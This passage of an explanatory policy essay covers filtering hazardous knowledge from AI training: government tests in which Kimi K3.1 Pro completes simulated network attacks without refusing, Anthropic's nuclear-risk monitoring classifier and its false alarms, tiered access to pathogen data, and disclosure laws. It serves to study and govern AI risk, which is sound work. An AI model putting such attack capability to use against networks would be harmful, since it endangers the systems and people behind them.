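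The comparison with K3 doesn't resolve this either, because K3.1 Pro had far more post-training of every kind. K3's low score may also have had other causes. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that K3's weakness at writing exploits may be due to distillation (training a model on another model's answers).

K3 could still do harm with a score of 33%. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that K3 completed an average of 17 steps of a simulated attack in British and American government tests, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models. The agencies concluded that it could attack small, weakly defended networks once someone had given it access. K3.1 Pro could therefore still have done some damage even if the cuts had taken it back to K3's level.

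### What an outside test added

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the released Kimi K3.1 Pro in December 2026. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls it the first open-weight model to reach Mythos 5's level on the institute's new simulated networks. Anthropic released Mythos 5 in June and restricts who can use it.

*Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026) reports that Kimi completed the attack on one company network in three of ten attempts, and Mythos 5 did so in two. On a harder version of the network, Kimi succeeded once and Mythos 5 came close. These numbers are small, and neither model broke into Zero Energy, which two OpenAI models had defeated. As before, nobody was defending these networks. Kimi didn't refuse any of the tasks, and each successful attack cost about $42.

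This confirms that the released model is good at hacking, but not that the cuts reduced that ability. To test that, AISI would need the version trained without the cuts, which Moonshot hasn't released. Other developers could publish the same comparison for their models, and ideally let an outside tester run both versions.

Moonshot justified releasing K3.1 Pro partly by arguing that it is weaker at hacking than closed models that have been public for at least three months. The company also says that open access helps defenders, such as people checking old code that rarely gets a security review. The comparison has some merit, because an attacker gains less from a model if better ones are already available. But closed models come with monitoring and refusals, and a company can withdraw them. AISI estimated in July that open-weight models trailed closed ones at hacking by four to seven months,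 which gives defenders some time to prepare, but not much.

### Defining a hazard when the details are secret

Moonshot could decide for itself what counted as cyberattack material, since much of it is public. Dangerous information about nuclear weapons is harder for a company to recognise, because governments keep the most important details secret.

Anthropic worked with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the US agency responsible for the country's nuclear weapons. The agency's staff spent a year testing Claude models in a secure environment, then wrote a list of signs that separate worrying conversations about weapons from harmless ones about energy, medicine or policy. They kept the list general enough to share with people who aren't allowed to see the classified information behind it, and Anthropic used it to build a classifier.

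Anthropic couldn't show the agency its users' conversations, so it generated hundreds of artificial prompts and asked the agency to confirm which were harmful. The classifier caught 94.8% of the harmful prompts and flagged none of the harmless ones. Its overall accuracy was 96.2%.

These figures imply that about 73% of the test prompts were harmful, since every error was a missed harmful prompt. In real use, nearly all conversations about nuclear subjects are harmless, so false alarms matter much more than they do in the test. If Anthropic used 300 prompts, about 80 were harmless. By the rule of three, finding no false alarms in 80 harmless prompts is compatible with a false-alarm rate of nearly 4%.

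After Anthropic began monitoring a share of real conversations, its classifier raised some false alarms. During a period of tension in the Middle East, it flagged people who were only discussing the news. A second program, which reviewed several flagged conversations together, correctly labelled these as harmless. The classifier also caught some of Anthropic's own testers, who didn't know it was running.

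This arrangement lets people who know the secrets define the hazard without revealing them, but the public can't inspect the list and has to trust both parties. The classifier screens conversations, not training data. A similar list might help a developer filter a corpus, but signs that a person is trying to build a weapon may not identify the documents that would help them.

Biology has no equally obvious authority. Most virology is public, and universities and companies do much of the research. Jassi Pannu of Johns Hopkins University complains in Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) that there is no expert-backed guidance on which data are risky, so developers have to "make their best guess".

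Developers have guessed differently about the risk of training on viral data. The makers of Evo 2 and ESM3-open left it out. *Protein Set Transformer* describes a model built specifically for viral proteins and reports that its developers judged the risk low, partly because only 0.2% of the viruses in their training data infect humans. Both decisions may be reasonable, but there is no common standard for checking them.

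### Restricting biological data at its source

Pannu and her colleagues want experts to set such a standard and apply it before the data reach developers. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) proposes five Biosecurity Data Levels, based on what a model could learn from the data.

| Level | What a model could learn | Main control on access |
|---|---|---|
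| 0 | Anything not covered below, which is the vast majority of biological data | None required |
| 1 | General patterns in viruses that infect eukaryotes | Managed access, with records of who uses the data |
| 2 | How certain animal viruses spread, including to new species | Verified identity |
| 3 | How dangerous human viruses are and how they respond to treatment | Approval for each use |
| 4 | What could make potential pandemic viruses worse | Screening in advance |

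At the top two levels, researchers would work in a trusted research environment, a secure computer system that holds the data. They would run their programs inside it and could take out only results that had passed a check. The system could also stop them from taking out a model trained on the most hazardous material. Health researchers in England already analyse patient records in a similar way, but nobody has yet done this for large-scale AI training.

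An independent board of experts would write the rules, which would apply to private companies as well as scientists with government grants. Researchers would classify their data before collecting it and could appeal decisions.

The rules would cover only newly created data. Viral sequences already in public databases would stay there, including the kind that Maiwald and colleagues used to undo their own filters. The people behind the proposal, who include Maiwald, expect future experiments to produce much more informative data. They also expect this data to be expensive to produce, while programs and computing power are easy to get. If they are right, controlling the data could keep people from adding missing abilities to an open-weight model.

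This depends on whether a dangerous model would really need the new data. Bloomfield and colleagues assume that measurements of what viruses do are more useful to a model than genetic sequences alone. They acknowledge that several models already make useful predictions from sequences, and that they would have to revise the levels if models can generalise well enough from sequences. There is some reason to doubt their assumption, because ESM3-open successfully predicted the shapes of viral proteins it had never trained on.

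The US National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025) raises a related objection. It concludes that nobody can tell in advance which data to remove to prevent harmful predictions, such as what makes a virus more virulent, while keeping the data a model needs for helpful ones, such as whether a virus used to deliver a vaccine is safe. Developers would mostly have to exclude large amounts of data. This is a stronger objection to narrow filters than to controlled access, since approved researchers would still have all the data.

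Supporters of open science worry most about delay. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026), a sympathetic blog post, considers how the levels would have worked in early 2020. Scientists shared the first genome of the new virus on 10 January, and vaccine makers were using it and later findings before the World Health Organization declared a pandemic in March. Some of those findings might have fallen under level 3 or 4.

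*Biological data governance in an age of AI* (Bloomfield, Black and colleagues, 2026), the version of the proposal that the post discusses, recommends lifting restrictions during an outbreak. But someone would have to recognise the emergency before its scale was clear. Automatically suspending the restrictions for any new human outbreak would reduce the delay, but it would also make the data available when they might be most vulnerable to misuse.

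Governments would also have to agree on the rules, because data published in one country are available everywhere. Jaime Yassif of NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, supports tiered access but considers it an open question how broad the restrictions need to be. NTI's *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026) proposes controlling access to the tools rather than the data, by checking that users are legitimate. These checks work for a model that runs on its developer's servers but not for one that people have already downloaded.

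### What the law requires

Current laws require developers to describe their training data and the risks their models pose, but the two disclosures are barely connected.

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data. Developers use an official template to list the main datasets and the web domains that supplied the most text, and to describe in general terms how they removed illegal content, a category that excludes most dual-use science. They must also document where their data came from and how they filtered it, and the EU's AI Office can request this documentation in confidence. Developers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce large-scale risks.

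California has separate laws for data and risk, both in force since January 2026. AB 2013 requires developers of generative AI to post a high-level summary of their datasets, including whether they cleaned or modified the data and why. This could reveal that a company filtered out weapons research, though a vague answer might satisfy the law. SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, summarise their risk assessments when they release a model, and report serious incidents within 15 days. They can leave out details to protect trade secrets or public safety.

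New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also requires large developers to publish frameworks but gives them only 72 hours to report an incident. A similar Illinois law, SB 315, takes effect at the same time and adds yearly independent audits from 2028.

None of these laws clearly requires a developer to search its training data for dangerous science. A list of web domains may show that a model was trained on a site with a million biology papers, but not which papers matter or what the model learned by combining them. A risk assessment may show that a model can help with a weapon without tracing that ability to any data. The EU's confidential documentation and the Illinois audits could reveal more, depending on what officials and auditors ask for.

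A law could require companies to tell a regulator what they searched for in their training data, how much they removed and how this affected the model. The reports would be confidential so that they don't guide attackers. For now, much depends on what companies choose to do. Anthropic voluntarily blocked the five worrying biology cases it reported in September 2026, but Gounder objects that there are no legal guardrails against such misuse.

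### Who bears the cost of exclusion

Leaving dangerous knowledge out of a model protects people who may never use the model, but it burdens mainly those who need the knowledge for their work. The online essay *On excluding dangerous information from training* argues that this burden is small because most legitimate users never need to know how to attack a computer or make a pathogen, and the few who do, such as professional security testers, can train specialised models. An attacker would have to do the same or obtain someone else's model, which takes skill, money and time.

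One reader replied that a model without security knowledge would write insecure code, and that users in a hurry would ignore any warning about it. That would also harm the people whose data the code is supposed to protect. The essay's author answered that writing safe code and attacking it require different knowledge, so a filter could keep information about common mistakes and how to avoid them while removing techniques that only attackers use. But Moonshot tried something similar, and its model still solved 81% of the hacking tasks. Even if the knowledge can be separated this way, removing what only attackers use may not achieve much.

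In biology, the people who lose most from safety restrictions are often those working to prevent the same harm. In interviews reported in *Virologist Opinions*, virologists said AI tools help them understand how diseases spread and which animal viruses might infect people, but they also worried that AI could contribute to dangerous research. *Predicting the evolutionary and functional landscapes of viruses*, which describes a virus model called LucaVirus, says biosafety concerns are one reason virologists haven't been able to make fuller use of general biology models. Virologists can build their own tools, as the essay recommends, but they have to pay for them, and releasing a tool publicly gives everyone else access too.

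Controlled access would hinder researchers less than exclusion if it works well. However, Bloomfield and colleagues note that American committees controlling access to human genetic data can take months to decide, that scientists have found some decisions arbitrary, and that appeals are difficult or impossible. A famous university can probably cope with these problems better than a small laboratory or a team in a poor country. To address them, the proposal includes deadlines, a right of appeal and public money for the secure computers, although users might have to pay fees.

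A researcher who loses out because a company filtered its training data has none of these protections. They may not even know that anything is missing, because a model that never learned a subject may give a wrong answer instead of a refusal that would reveal the restriction. Developers could reduce this harm without weakening the filter by stating which subjects they removed and telling qualified people where to find a model that covers them.
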